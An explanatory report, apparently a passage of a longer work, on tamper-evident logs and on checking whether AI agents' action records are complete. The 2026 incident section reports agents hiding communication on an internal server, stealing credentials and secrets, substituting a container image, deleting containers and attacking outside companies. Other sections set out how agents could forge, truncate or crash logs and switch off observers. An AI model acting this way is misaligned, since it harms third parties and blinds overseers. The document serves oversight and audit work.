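| 4 | 09:41, email the third author | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄) |

The last hash, h₄, is called the head, and it depends on all four entries. If someone changes entry 2 to "list files", a reader who recomputes h₂ will get a different value from the stored one. Replacing the stored h₂ as well only moves the mismatch to entry 3.

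But computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who can write to the whole log can change entry 2, recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄, and leave a chain that passes every check. Removing the last entries doesn't even require recomputing hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for biosecurity screening of AI agents that work on genomes, explains that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". If someone deletes everything after entry 2, the remaining entries look like a complete log.

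Both kinds of tampering show if another party already holds h₄ and the number of entries.

| What happened to the log | Does the chain alone reveal it? | Does the chain reveal it if another party holds h₄? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changed only the text of entry 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Someone removed entries 3 and 4 | No | Yes |
| Someone changed entry 2 and recomputed the later hashes | No | Yes |
| The logging program never wrote entry 2 | No | No |

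The last row is an example of the corollary on integrity that Zhao and colleagues proved, and no method of sealing changes it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine. It supplies the current head of its hash chain on request so that operators can store a copy elsewhere. Its checker reports whether the first fault is a missing sequence number, a broken link or an altered entry, so an investigator knows where to start.

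Who holds the head matters more than how the chain is designed. In the current release of *BioFirewall*, one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, and so could rewrite the log from any point. Storage that only accepts new entries has the same weakness if the log's operator runs it, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges. To check its agent, the publisher can keep the head in an account that the agent's key can't open. An author who suspects the publisher needs a head that someone outside the company has held since before the dispute.

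### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed exactly this text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the log's operator signs the head of the hash chain, an intruder without the private key can't sign a replacement chain. But anyone who can use that key, including an agent, can rewrite the log and sign it again.

A signature doesn't prove when it was made, because the signer can write any date. RFC 3161, an internet standard, addresses this with trusted timestamps. The operator sends the hash of the chain's head to an outside authority, which adds the time and signs both. This proves that the head existed by then. If an agent rebuilt the chain on Friday, it could not get a Wednesday timestamp for the new head. However, a timestamped entry could still describe something that happened hours earlier or never happened.

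AWS signs its digests with its own key, so the agent could delete files but not forge replacements. If every digest is present and correctly linked, and every log file matches the hash in its digest, the publisher can extend its finding to cover the twelve hours from 02:00 to 14:00. Removing the last few digests would leave an obvious gap, because one is due every hour. The digests can't restore the entries in a missing log file, though.

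### Entries written before a break-in

A program that signs its own log normally keeps the key on the same machine, so an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key. In 1997, Bellare and Yee defined forward integrity, the property that such an intruder still can't change earlier entries without detection. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to achieve it. An earlier version of their paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps:

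1. The logging machine and a trusted machine share a secret starting key.
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the newest hash. Only someone with the same key can produce that code.
3. The logging machine hashes the key to get the next one and permanently erases the old key.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 can't recover the key for entry 499. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the starting one, so it will detect the missing codes. When the log is finished, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases the last key, so an intruder who arrives later can't cut the log short and close it at an earlier point.

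Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge several limits. Once intruders control the logging machine, they can make it write anything. No cryptographic method can prevent them from deleting entries; that would take something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. Tampering can't be detected until the logging machine next contacts the trusted one. The trusted machine could also forge entries itself, because it knows the starting key.

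They consider forward integrity useful only where no fast, reliable link to a trusted machine is available. Most office agents need a constant network connection to work, so it is usually simpler to send each entry straight to storage the agent can't reach. Forward integrity is more useful for an agent on a device that is often offline.

### Merkle trees

To check an old entry in a hash chain against the head, a reader has to process every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach estimated that this might take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million entries. Their design needed 3 KB because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree.

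transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains such a tree with four records. The logging software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes together. The final value is the tree head, and changing any record changes it.

If the hashes of the publisher's four entries are a, b, c and d, the tree head is H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)). To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the log's operator supplies a and H(c ‖ d), which together are called an inclusion proof. The reader computes b from the text of entry 2, combines it with the two supplied hashes and checks that the result equals the head. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

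A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose an auditor holds the head from when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the operator supplies five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor rebuilds the old head from the hashes for entries 1 to 3, and the new head from all five. If both match, the auditor knows that nobody has changed the first three entries, without having to read them.

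Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on both kinds of proof. It now covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same kind of log to agents' actions. Such logs are probably fast enough for agents, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core in 2009.

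A dishonest operator can still keep two versions of a log. It might show the publisher a version that contains the deletion at 09:21 and the auditor a version without it. Each version has its own head, and all its proofs are valid, so the deception shows only when someone compares the two heads. Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who submits entries to pass the heads they receive to auditors. The operator can also publish each head where everybody sees the same one, such as in a newspaper. An outside party that collects heads and checks them for consistency is often called a witness. If the operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular head, it can tamper freely with the entries under it.

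### Proving that an entry is absent

Inclusion and consistency proofs don't show that a log lacks an entry. In a log ordered by time, a record of a particular file's deletion could be anywhere, so a reader would have to check every entry to rule it out. If the entries are sorted by a key, such as a file number, a short proof that an entry is absent is possible.

Suppose a storage provider ends each day by publishing the head of a tree that lists the numbers of all files deleted that day. Today the eight leaves, from left to right, are 3, 8, 15, 21, 30, 42, 57 and 60. The publisher wants to know whether file 25 is on the list, and the provider answers with two inclusion proofs:

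- The proof for 21 contains the hash of leaf 15, the combined hash of 3 and 8, and the combined hash of the four leaves from 30 to 60.
- The proof for 30 contains the hash of leaf 42, the combined hash of 57 and 60, and the combined hash of the four leaves from 3 to 21.

The proofs for 21 and 30 must both produce the published head. They also show where each leaf is, because the order in which the publisher joined the hashes determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. Here, 21 is the last leaf in the left half of the tree and 30 is the first in the right half, so they are neighbours. In a tree sorted by number, 25 could only be between them, so it is not in the tree. To prove that 70 is absent, the provider would show that 60 is the last leaf.

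The proof shows that 25 is absent only if the tree is in order. If the provider had put 25 after 60, then 21 and 30 would still be neighbours and the proof would still pass. At least one auditor therefore has to read the whole tree and check the order. Everyone else who holds the same head can rely on that check.

Sorting makes it harder to show that nobody removed an old entry, because new entries go into the middle of the tree. Without a check for removals, the storage provider could drop 25 from a later version of the list and then give a valid proof that it was absent. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* describes this problem in CONIKS, a system that publishes users' encryption keys. CONIKS users can't efficiently check that each new version keeps all the old entries, so they have to check their own key in every version. If 0.001% of a billion users changed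 their keys each day, the proofs would use 111 GB of bandwidth per second. Some systems avoid this problem by keeping a log in time order and building the sorted tree from it, so that auditors can rebuild the tree and compare.

Crosby and Wallach's design can prove absence without sorting. Entries can be flagged, for example as deletions, and every node above a flagged entry carries the same flag. The hashes cover the flags. When a reader asks for all deletions, the operator supplies the flagged entries and shows that every part of the tree it left out is unflagged. If the top node has no deletion flag, no entry in the log is flagged as a deletion. But Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever submits an entry flags it correctly, and an agent that wrote its own entries could flag a deletion as something else. The operator also has to choose the flags when creating the log, so readers can't use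 this method to check for a kind of entry that nobody anticipated.

A valid proof of either kind shows that the log with that head has no entry for a deletion of file 25, though someone could still have deleted the file without leaving an entry. In the formula for an empty search, the proof removes the risk that the search overlooked an entry, but it doesn't change the chance that a deletion would have left one.

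### Three proposals for agents' logs

Three proposals from 2026 use these methods to seal the logs of AI agents, and they differ in what they claim about completeness.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes packing the log of an agent's session into one file with a signature, a public key and a program that checks the log. Stone claims that anyone can use this file to verify that "every action in the session is accounted for and unmodified".

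In Stone's log, the hash of each entry covers the tool's name, the type of action, the cost and the time, but not the tool's input, its output or any error message. Stone left these out so that operators can shorten outputs and hide passwords without breaking the chain. As a result, someone could change the name of a deleted file or the recipient of an email and the log would still pass verification. They could also change the stored copy of code the agent ran in a browser, even though Stone calls that copy "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran".

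The signature is optional, and nothing ties the key in the file to a known owner. Someone who rewrites the log can leave out the signature or sign with a new key, and the checker will still report success. The checker also comes from the party being audited, though Stone offers a separate copy. A session with no entries passes too, so an agent that recorded none of its actions could supply a valid file.

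Later in the draft, Stone defines completeness more narrowly, to mean that nobody has inserted or deleted entries in the chain. He also concedes that an agent that controls its own logging could fabricate a consistent chain from the start, and recommends a separate logging process for important uses. The draft includes no measurements.

*Agent Audit Trail*, the IETF draft by Sharif, protects more of each record because every hash covers the entire previous record. Signatures are also optional here, and the agent signs with its own key, so it could rewrite the log and sign it again. Sharif recommends storing a hash of the whole session elsewhere, which would expose such a rewrite. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing add about 2 milliseconds per record.

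Sharif's draft does not permit gaps in the chain, but a reader can't tell whether the agent left out a record, because the chain stays unbroken if the record was never written. The draft recommends but does not require a closing record that gives the number of records in the session. If the closing record is missing, monitoring software should treat the session as having crashed and add one itself. An agent could therefore delete its last few records and make the loss look like a crash.

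The draft also allows for privacy law, which may require an operator to erase personal data. The operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash, and the checker accepts the mismatch. Someone with write access could use a tombstone to hide an incriminating record. The tombstone would still show that a record had existed at that time, but nobody could verify what kind of action it described. *aiAuthZ* handles erasure better. Its hashes cover a digest of the sensitive content rather than the encrypted content, so the operator can erase the content without breaking the chain or losing the outcome of each decision.

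*Agent Flight Recorder* combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for each batch of 100 events. It publishes a hash for each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. To test the design, its developers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often the checker detected the changes.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
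|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the final event, which has no later entry to expose the change. These edits left the other hashes unchanged, so the high scores in the first three rows don't show how well the chain or tree would perform against an intruder who recomputes every hash. The last row is closer to that case, and only the published hashes helped there.

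The full system added about 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes of storage. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If an agent produces one event a second, up to 100 seconds of its log are unpublished at any time, and an intruder could rewrite that part. The measurements come mostly from simulated work, though five real coding runs showed a similar pattern of delays.

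*Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal", so it does not claim that its log contains every action. To make the recorder harder to bypass, the paper suggests using secure hardware to run the component that passes on tool calls. The hardware can prove which software it is running, so an outsider could check that nobody had disabled the recording, though there might still be other ways to bypass it. The developers have not built this.

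### Why early sealing is worthwhile

Sealing can't correct a log that was false from the start. In one test, a hash chain detected none of 28 false records. But sealing limits when someone can falsify a log. Without a seal, a dishonest operator can wait for a dispute, learn which entries matter and change only those. Once an outsider holds the head, any omission or false entry must date from before then, when the operator may not have known that anyone would ask. The head also gives an honest operator good evidence against an accusation of later editing.

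The message board from the July attack on Hugging Face would have been easier to trust if OpenAI had saved a 32-byte hash of all its messages on 12 July, out of the agents' reach. Investigators could then have checked whether every message from before that point was still present and unchanged in the later copy. Recovering a deleted message would have required a full copy, so it is best to store one along with the hash.

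Suppliers sometimes advertise logs as "complete and tamper-proof". A buyer can test for tampering by checking the log's signatures and hash chain against keys and a chain head that another party holds, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. To test completeness, the buyer needs a second record to compare with the log.

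## Checking an agent's record against a second record

A buyer checking whether an agent's log is complete will often find no second record to compare it with. Dai and colleagues searched sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They found none. Three of the frameworks kept an append-only log, but each framework wrote its own log.

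An AI model searched each framework's source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the search and also found no such record. People checked a sample of the audit's other results but not this one, so this finding depends on the two models having read the code correctly. The search excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

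### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records

The researchers then kept their own record of what five of these harnesses did, which revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model to send a single call. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection, yet the resulting file looks complete.

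In 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, the record lacked at least one tool call. The model had sent 412 calls, and 37 of them (9%) were missing. For 21 of the missing calls, the model had sent several calls at once, and for 14 it had included an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the other two.

SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, so they presumably never ran. Someone checking what the agent did to its files would therefore miss little. But someone using the record to show that the agent never tried to delete a file could be wrong, because one of the refused calls might have been such an attempt.

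Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records from the five harnesses with records of their own and judged that 33 of the harness records would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of those.

### Matching in both directions

Reconciliation means matching two records entry by entry, in both directions, to find what each one lacks. Suppose the publisher compares its harness record with the log of a mail gateway, and finds this for the hour from nine to ten:

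| Harness record | Gateway log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14, email to the first author | 09:14, delivered to the first author | Match |
| 09:30, email to the second author | 09:30, delivered to the second author | Match |
| 09:41, email to the third author | No entry | Only in the harness record |
| No entry | 09:44, delivered to a bookseller | Only in the gateway log |

If the publisher looked up only the three emails the agent claimed to have sent, it would find that one is unconfirmed but miss the email to the bookseller. It has to start from the gateway log to find that one. Each unmatched entry then needs an explanation. The third email may have failed or left by another route, and a person using the same account may have written to the bookseller.

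Zhao and colleagues recommend this two-way comparison for any claim that all of an agent's external actions are logged. The second record should come from a point that every relevant action must pass through.

Dai and colleagues chose two such points. At the connection to the model, the harness has to send its requests through a proxy that logs each request and reply. In the operating system, a separate process logs every program that starts and every file that changes. The combined record, which they call a ledger, is hash-chained, and an outside service timestamps its newest entry. Another small program copies the harness record as the harness writes it, so later edits would show.

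Two checks then compare the ledger of model traffic with the harness record, one unit of text at a time. A unit is a passage by the model, the arguments of a tool call or the output of a tool. The first check searches the harness record for every unit in the ledger. If a unit is missing, the harness left it out. The second check searches the ledger for every unit in the harness record. If a unit is missing, someone invented it or changed its wording.

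Harnesses legitimately write some text that they never send to the model, such as a closing status message, so the second check needs a list of exemptions for each type of record. The researchers defined these exemptions by where the text appears and how it relates to other entries. An early draft exempted passages that contained certain phrases, but the researchers dropped that rule because a harness could get a false entry exempted by including those phrases.

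Neither check covers the logged programs and file changes, because the harness record has no matching entries to compare them with. If the agent's "tidy" script removed twelve files from the local disk, both checks would pass even though the ledger would show the changes. Someone would have to search the operating-system entries separately to find them.

### How many false records the checks caught

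The experiments used fourteen short programming tasks and models from three companies. In the first, the researchers modified a harness called aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it recorded the model as saying that every test had passed, which the model had never said. The harness's own hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but the two checks detected the false records in all of them.

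For most of the later tests, a script removed, changed or added one unit in a copy of a record.

| Test | False records caught | Unaltered records flagged by the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Harness writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered copies, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| New records, each checked without its original | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
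| Rules fixed before the runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The same rules on two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

An auditor normally has no original to compare with, so the result of 109 out of 115 is more informative than the 98. The number of false alarms in that test depended heavily on the exemptions. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the second check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of the 37 ended with a tool output that the harness had never sent back to the model. The researchers then read the records and added exemptions, which reduced the false alarms to one. They acknowledge that this is not a clean measurement.

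They therefore fixed every rule and exemption, then carried out 84 more runs of the fourteen tasks with GPT-5.5. The checks caught all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 changed passages and 29 of 30 omissions, with no false alarms. By the rule of three, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%, even if the runs were independent. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a different task, the second check flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lax to raise an alarm.

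The missing SWE-agent calls are a more realistic test of the search for omissions, because no script created them. The first check flagged 15 of the 19 records that lacked a call (79%), compared with 97% of the omissions planted by the script. An estimate of capture probability based only on planted omissions might therefore be too high.

The researchers also gave a DeepSeek model the rules and the ledger's contents and had it try to slip one false passage into each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated text the agent's model had actually written, and all passed because the check tested only whether the text appeared somewhere in the ledger. A stricter check, in which each ledger entry could normally confirm only one unit, caught all 50 attempts in the second round after a repair. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

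In the hardest case, the researchers modified a harness to change failed test results into passes before either the model or the record received them. In the 11 runs where this happened, the logged model traffic contained the same false result as the harness record, so comparing the two did not reveal the change. But the operating-system log included the test program's exit code, which still indicated a failure. A check of exit codes caught all 11 runs and flagged none of 14 ordinary ones.

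### Readers without a ledger

Dai and colleagues also tested whether careful readers could spot the alterations from the harness record alone. Three AI models read 115 altered records and the 115 originals, each in a separate session. Twenty people also read them, with three people assigned to each copy and the majority verdict counted.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged | Omissions flagged |
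|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five intact records. Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly better at telling altered records from intact ones. Suppose someone has removed an entry from 100 of 1,000 records. Claude Sonnet 5 would miss 61 of those and pass about 850 of the intact ones, so 6.7% of the records it passed would still lack an entry. If the ledger checks missed one omission in 30, they would reduce that share to about 0.4%.

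These alterations were unusually careful. The researchers improved their script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Readers would probably catch more crude falsifications like those in the July 2026 transcripts. The readers also had no ledger, so the comparison measures the value of a second record and doesn't show that software reads better than people.

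Omissions are harder to notice than additions because they leave no trace in the record. When the researchers asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged as doubtful 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones, which is little better than guessing. It flagged all 14 that contained the invented test report. But it quoted that report as the agent's own account every time when the researchers asked only what had happened in those 14 runs.

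The models also overestimated how much of their evidence went beyond the agent's own words. The researchers asked them to cite passages for their answers and to mark which ones rested on more than the agent's account. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 87% of its citations this way, but a mechanical check of who had written each passage found that only 69% qualified. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro 94% and 48%. An investigator who has a model review a transcript should therefore check who wrote each cited passage rather than rely on the model's statement that the log "confirms" something.

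Giving the models the ledger did not help them identify the fault the agent had worked on. The researchers did not test whether the ledger helped the models find alterations, so the evidence for its value comes from the mechanical comparison.

### What the ledger misses

Like the provider's copies, the logged model traffic usually lacks the last tool output of a run, so the second check can't confirm that output. One of the two alterations missed in the test with fixed rules was in a final output, where the script had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED". An exit code would expose that change but not other changes to the text.

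The comparison also skips text shorter than 20 characters, so it would miss "rm statement17.pdf", an 18-character command that deletes a file. An auditor who wants to rule out deletions should lower this limit for tool calls, even if that causes more false alarms.

A ledger can support a finding that an agent did not do something only if nothing bypasses the ledger. In the runs with fixed rules, the researchers enforced this by placing each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. An office agent could not work under that restriction because it has to reach mail and storage services. The publisher would have to route that traffic through a recorder too, and block every other exit.

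The method also depends on the ledger's operator being honest. In the researchers' design, the harness can't rewrite the ledger, but the owner of the database can. The model provider's stored copies of the calls give outsiders a partial check on this. For the 84 runs with fixed rules, the researchers rebuilt the model traffic from the provider's copies of all 708 calls and got the same result from both checks on every run. But when they added two more harnesses, which receive the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An outsider would have to trust the operator about the remaining 27%.

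No task lasted more than seven minutes, and none involved sending email or managing cloud storage. Longer runs may create more gaps. In two aider records, for instance, the missing text was the model's summary of the earlier conversation, and harnesses need such summaries more often as conversations grow.

The ledger adds little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond per model call. The ledger needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the harness record, though the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because it kept a new copy whenever a harness rewrote its file. Each type of record also needs 15 to 26 lines of code to split it into units. Keeping that code up to date may be a greater burden than the storage, since a harness can change its format with any new release.

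### Observers inside the operating system

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a recorder, *AgentSight*, that needs no proxy. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. AgentSight reads the agent's messages to and from the model just before encryption and just after decryption. It also follows every program the agent starts and links those programs' actions to the model's replies. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page made an agent send a system file containing account details to an outside server. AgentSight captured every step from opening the page to sending the file.

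However, AgentSight follows only the agent's own programs and those they start. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent adds an entry to the system's list of scheduled jobs and exits. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the job, which opens a connection to an attacker. AgentSight does not record the job because the scheduler, not the agent, started it.

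AgentLoupe handles this by labelling every file the agent writes. Any other program that opens or runs a labelled file inherits the label, so an investigator can trace the connection back to the exchange with the model that led to it. The system worked in this case and in one other. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread, so if a search finds no labelled deletions, that is weak evidence that the agent didn't cause any.

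Both systems slow the agent down only slightly.

| Task | AgentSight, as measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, as measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These figures are averages of three or five runs, so differences of a percentage point or two may be due to chance. In one measurement, AgentLoupe with its labels switched off appeared to make compiling slightly faster.

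Kernel observers discard many events to keep the volume manageable, and AgentLoupe lets users exclude more. Before relying on a search that finds nothing, an investigator has to check these filters and whether the agent had administrator rights, because it could probably have used them to switch the observer off.

### Earlier systems for mutual checking

The idea of comparing separately written records is older than AI agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. Any other computer can request that log, replay it through a correct copy of the software and look for differences. A message that correct software would never have sent is proof of a fault. If a computer fails to acknowledge a message, however, the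 others can only suspect it, because the message may have been delayed.

The replay works only if correct software always responds to the same inputs in the same way. AI agents don't, so a different result on a second run doesn't prove that an agent misbehaved. The harness is more predictable, so in principle an auditor could feed the model's recorded replies and the tools' recorded outputs into a clean copy of the harness and check whether it writes the same record.

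If PeerReview has to detect every fault that affects a correct computer, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers, so doubling the network quadruples the traffic. Haeberlen and colleagues found that this limits PeerReview to networks of hundreds of computers. If users accept a small chance of missing a fault, the traffic grows much more slowly.

*Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) describes running an unmodified program inside a simulated computer, which records evidence that auditors can later use to check whether the program behaved as intended. An operator could run an agent's harness this way without rewriting it, though the model would normally still be on another company's machines.

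The PeerReview paper also describes two faults that comparing logs can't expose. A weather station can report a light breeze as a gale, and every log will accurately record the false report. And if a faulty computer sends an improper message to another that helps hide it, the rest of the network may never detect it.

### When both records miss the same action

Two records can agree because both are right or because both failed in the same way. When the harness reported false test results, for example, the harness record and the logged model traffic agreed because both got the false result from the harness. The provider's 708 matching copies are good evidence that nobody changed the logged traffic, but they are copies of the same messages, so a deletion that doesn't appear in any message would be missing from both the log and the copies.

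Separate programs can also fail on the same input. In one of Dai and colleagues' runs, the harness's file contained 4.5 million null characters, and both programs that write the ledger crashed. The researchers fixed the programs and rebuilt that run's ledger from the files on disk. An agent that discovered such an input could use it to stop both programs at once. Two logs can also share an administrator, a machine or a network connection, so one break-in or power cut could affect both.

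If two records miss events independently, comparing them lets an auditor estimate how many events both missed. Suppose the harness record lists 90 deletions in a month, the storage provider's log lists 80, and 72 appear in both. The harness record contains 72 of the provider's 80, or 90%. If the records are independent, it should also contain about 90% of all deletions, which puts the total at about 100. The two records together list 98 different deletions (90 + 80 − 72), so about two are missing from both.

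This is the capture-recapture method that biologists use to count animals, and it fails if some actions can't appear in either record. Suppose the agent made another 20 deletions by a route that neither record covers. The counts would still be 90, 80 and 72, so the publisher would still estimate that only two deletions were missing from both records, and no calculation from those records could reveal the other 20.

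The publisher therefore has to look for shared failures directly. It can find out where each record gets its information, who administers it, and which machines it depends on. It can also make test deletions by several routes and check whether both records miss the same ones.

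## Negative findings in the agent incidents of 2026

After the agent incidents of 2026, the organisations involved made many statements about what the agents had not done. Outsiders can judge these statements only on published evidence, which leaves most of them "undecidable". The organisations may hold unpublished records that would settle the matter, so this verdict is not a reason to doubt the statements.

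### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the two companies then discovered that they were investigating the same attack.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in Artifactory, the internal software store that agents had used as a message board. Responders found that agents had been keeping attack code and stolen credentials in an account at an outside storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Some of the credentials were for Hugging Face. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face about them, it learned that the company had already replaced two while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account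 and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

The two credentials alone would not have proved that OpenAI's agents took part in the attack. Agents collected some of their Hugging Face credentials from public web pages, where another intruder could have found them too, and OpenAI doesn't say whether these two came from there. But an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use both OpenAI's internal server and the agents' storage account, and the two companies gathered this evidence separately. The match is therefore strong evidence that the agents were involved.

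OpenAI says it has no evidence that an earlier episode, in May, is connected to the July attack, and the same kind of comparison could test this claim. On 26 May, agents on another task found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository and a program that relayed web requests. Searching Hugging Face's July records for the May accounts and the relay's address could reveal a direct link. The two could also be connected because the July agents had learned the behaviour earlier, but no search for shared credentials would reveal that. OpenAI says that the model behind most of the July attack had been trained while agents had the unintended message board and internet access.

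OpenAI's monitoring picked up warning signs before the attack. On 27 June, it flagged a scan of the research network, which responders traced to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Although the tool had recorded the activity and people had looked at it, the lack of a serious incident report in June did not mean that nothing was wrong.

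### The substituted software image

From 9 July, an agent tried to gain control of its target by replacing the target's container image, the packaged software from which a container starts. Artifactory, which kept local copies of images from outside sources, interpreted a request from the agent in two different ways. It fetched the agent's image from the Organization 1 account but stored it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. If OpenAI's systems had then started a target container from that name, they could have run the agent's software.

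OpenAI confirmed the substitution but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image". It didn't say which logs it searched or what period they covered.

A download of the image should have left several traces. Artifactory could have logged the request, the machine that ran the image could have logged the container starting, and the agent would probably have mentioned its success in its transcript or on the message board. If OpenAI checked all of these, it probably did not miss a download. However, the search would have to use the image's hash or the time of the download, because the substituted image had the same name as the trusted one.

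Artifactory's own logs may be unreliable because agents gained administrator rights over it on 13 July. A log on another system would be safer, but on 19 July agents also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's secrets store. These secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say whether an agent could have used these credentials to silence or alter the monitoring.

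Investigators also couldn't rely on what was still running when they arrived. OpenAI's timeline lists containers and storage volumes that agents had created and that were deleted at 17:11 UTC on 19 July. It doesn't identify who deleted them, but responders didn't begin stopping the test runs until 26 minutes later, so it was probably the agents. OpenAI evidently had some record of the deleted containers, since they appear in its timeline, but someone who looked only for surviving ones would have missed them.

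### OpenAI's customer data

OpenAI says that the activity had "no impact on OpenAI's customer data, product functionality, or availability". This is a stronger claim than saying it found no evidence of harm, and OpenAI doesn't name a record that supports it.

The best evidence that customer data was not accessed would be proof that no route led to it from the research systems. But by 19 July, agents had administrator rights over a cluster of machines and had read the 956 secrets. OpenAI would have to identify every secret that could give access to a system containing customer data, then search that system's logs for each use of the secret. The search would have to cover every user and program and run to the date OpenAI replaced the secret, which could be well after the agents stopped running.

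OpenAI may have done all this. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to "validate key findings", but does not say whether this finding was one of them. The separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research can't confirm the claim because it didn't cover the extent of the security breach.

OpenAI gives better evidence for a much narrower negative finding about Hugging Face. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for one of Hugging Face's machines and tried to read secrets from the wider cluster, but the cluster denied the requests. The denials are direct evidence that this agent's attempts failed, but other agents read production secrets using different access.

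### Effects on other companies

OpenAI says it has not identified evidence of any effect on Organization 1's data or systems "beyond the use of the Organization 1 user account". OpenAI could see the agents' transcripts and what the agents had left in the account, but Organization 1 holds the logs of its internal systems. OpenAI doesn't cite any finding by Organization 1, and outsiders can't ask for one because OpenAI withholds the organization's name.

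The exception for the user account also leaves out the person most directly affected. The account belonged to a customer of the service whose credential had been exposed on a public website. An agent used the account to add a new label to an existing set of container images, and the agents stored stolen data and attack code there for several days. The finding may therefore be true of the service and still not reassure the customer.

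Agents broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on its platform, gained full control of the program's container and used it to relay requests. OpenAI quotes Modal's confirmation that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". Modal holds the logs of the machines underneath the container, so its statement is better evidence than OpenAI's opinion would be. But Modal has an interest in reporting no compromise, and the quotation doesn't include what it searched. An escape was also a real possibility, since agents in the same series of tests broke out of containers at OpenAI. The public evidence is therefore not enough to confirm or refute Modal's claim, though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

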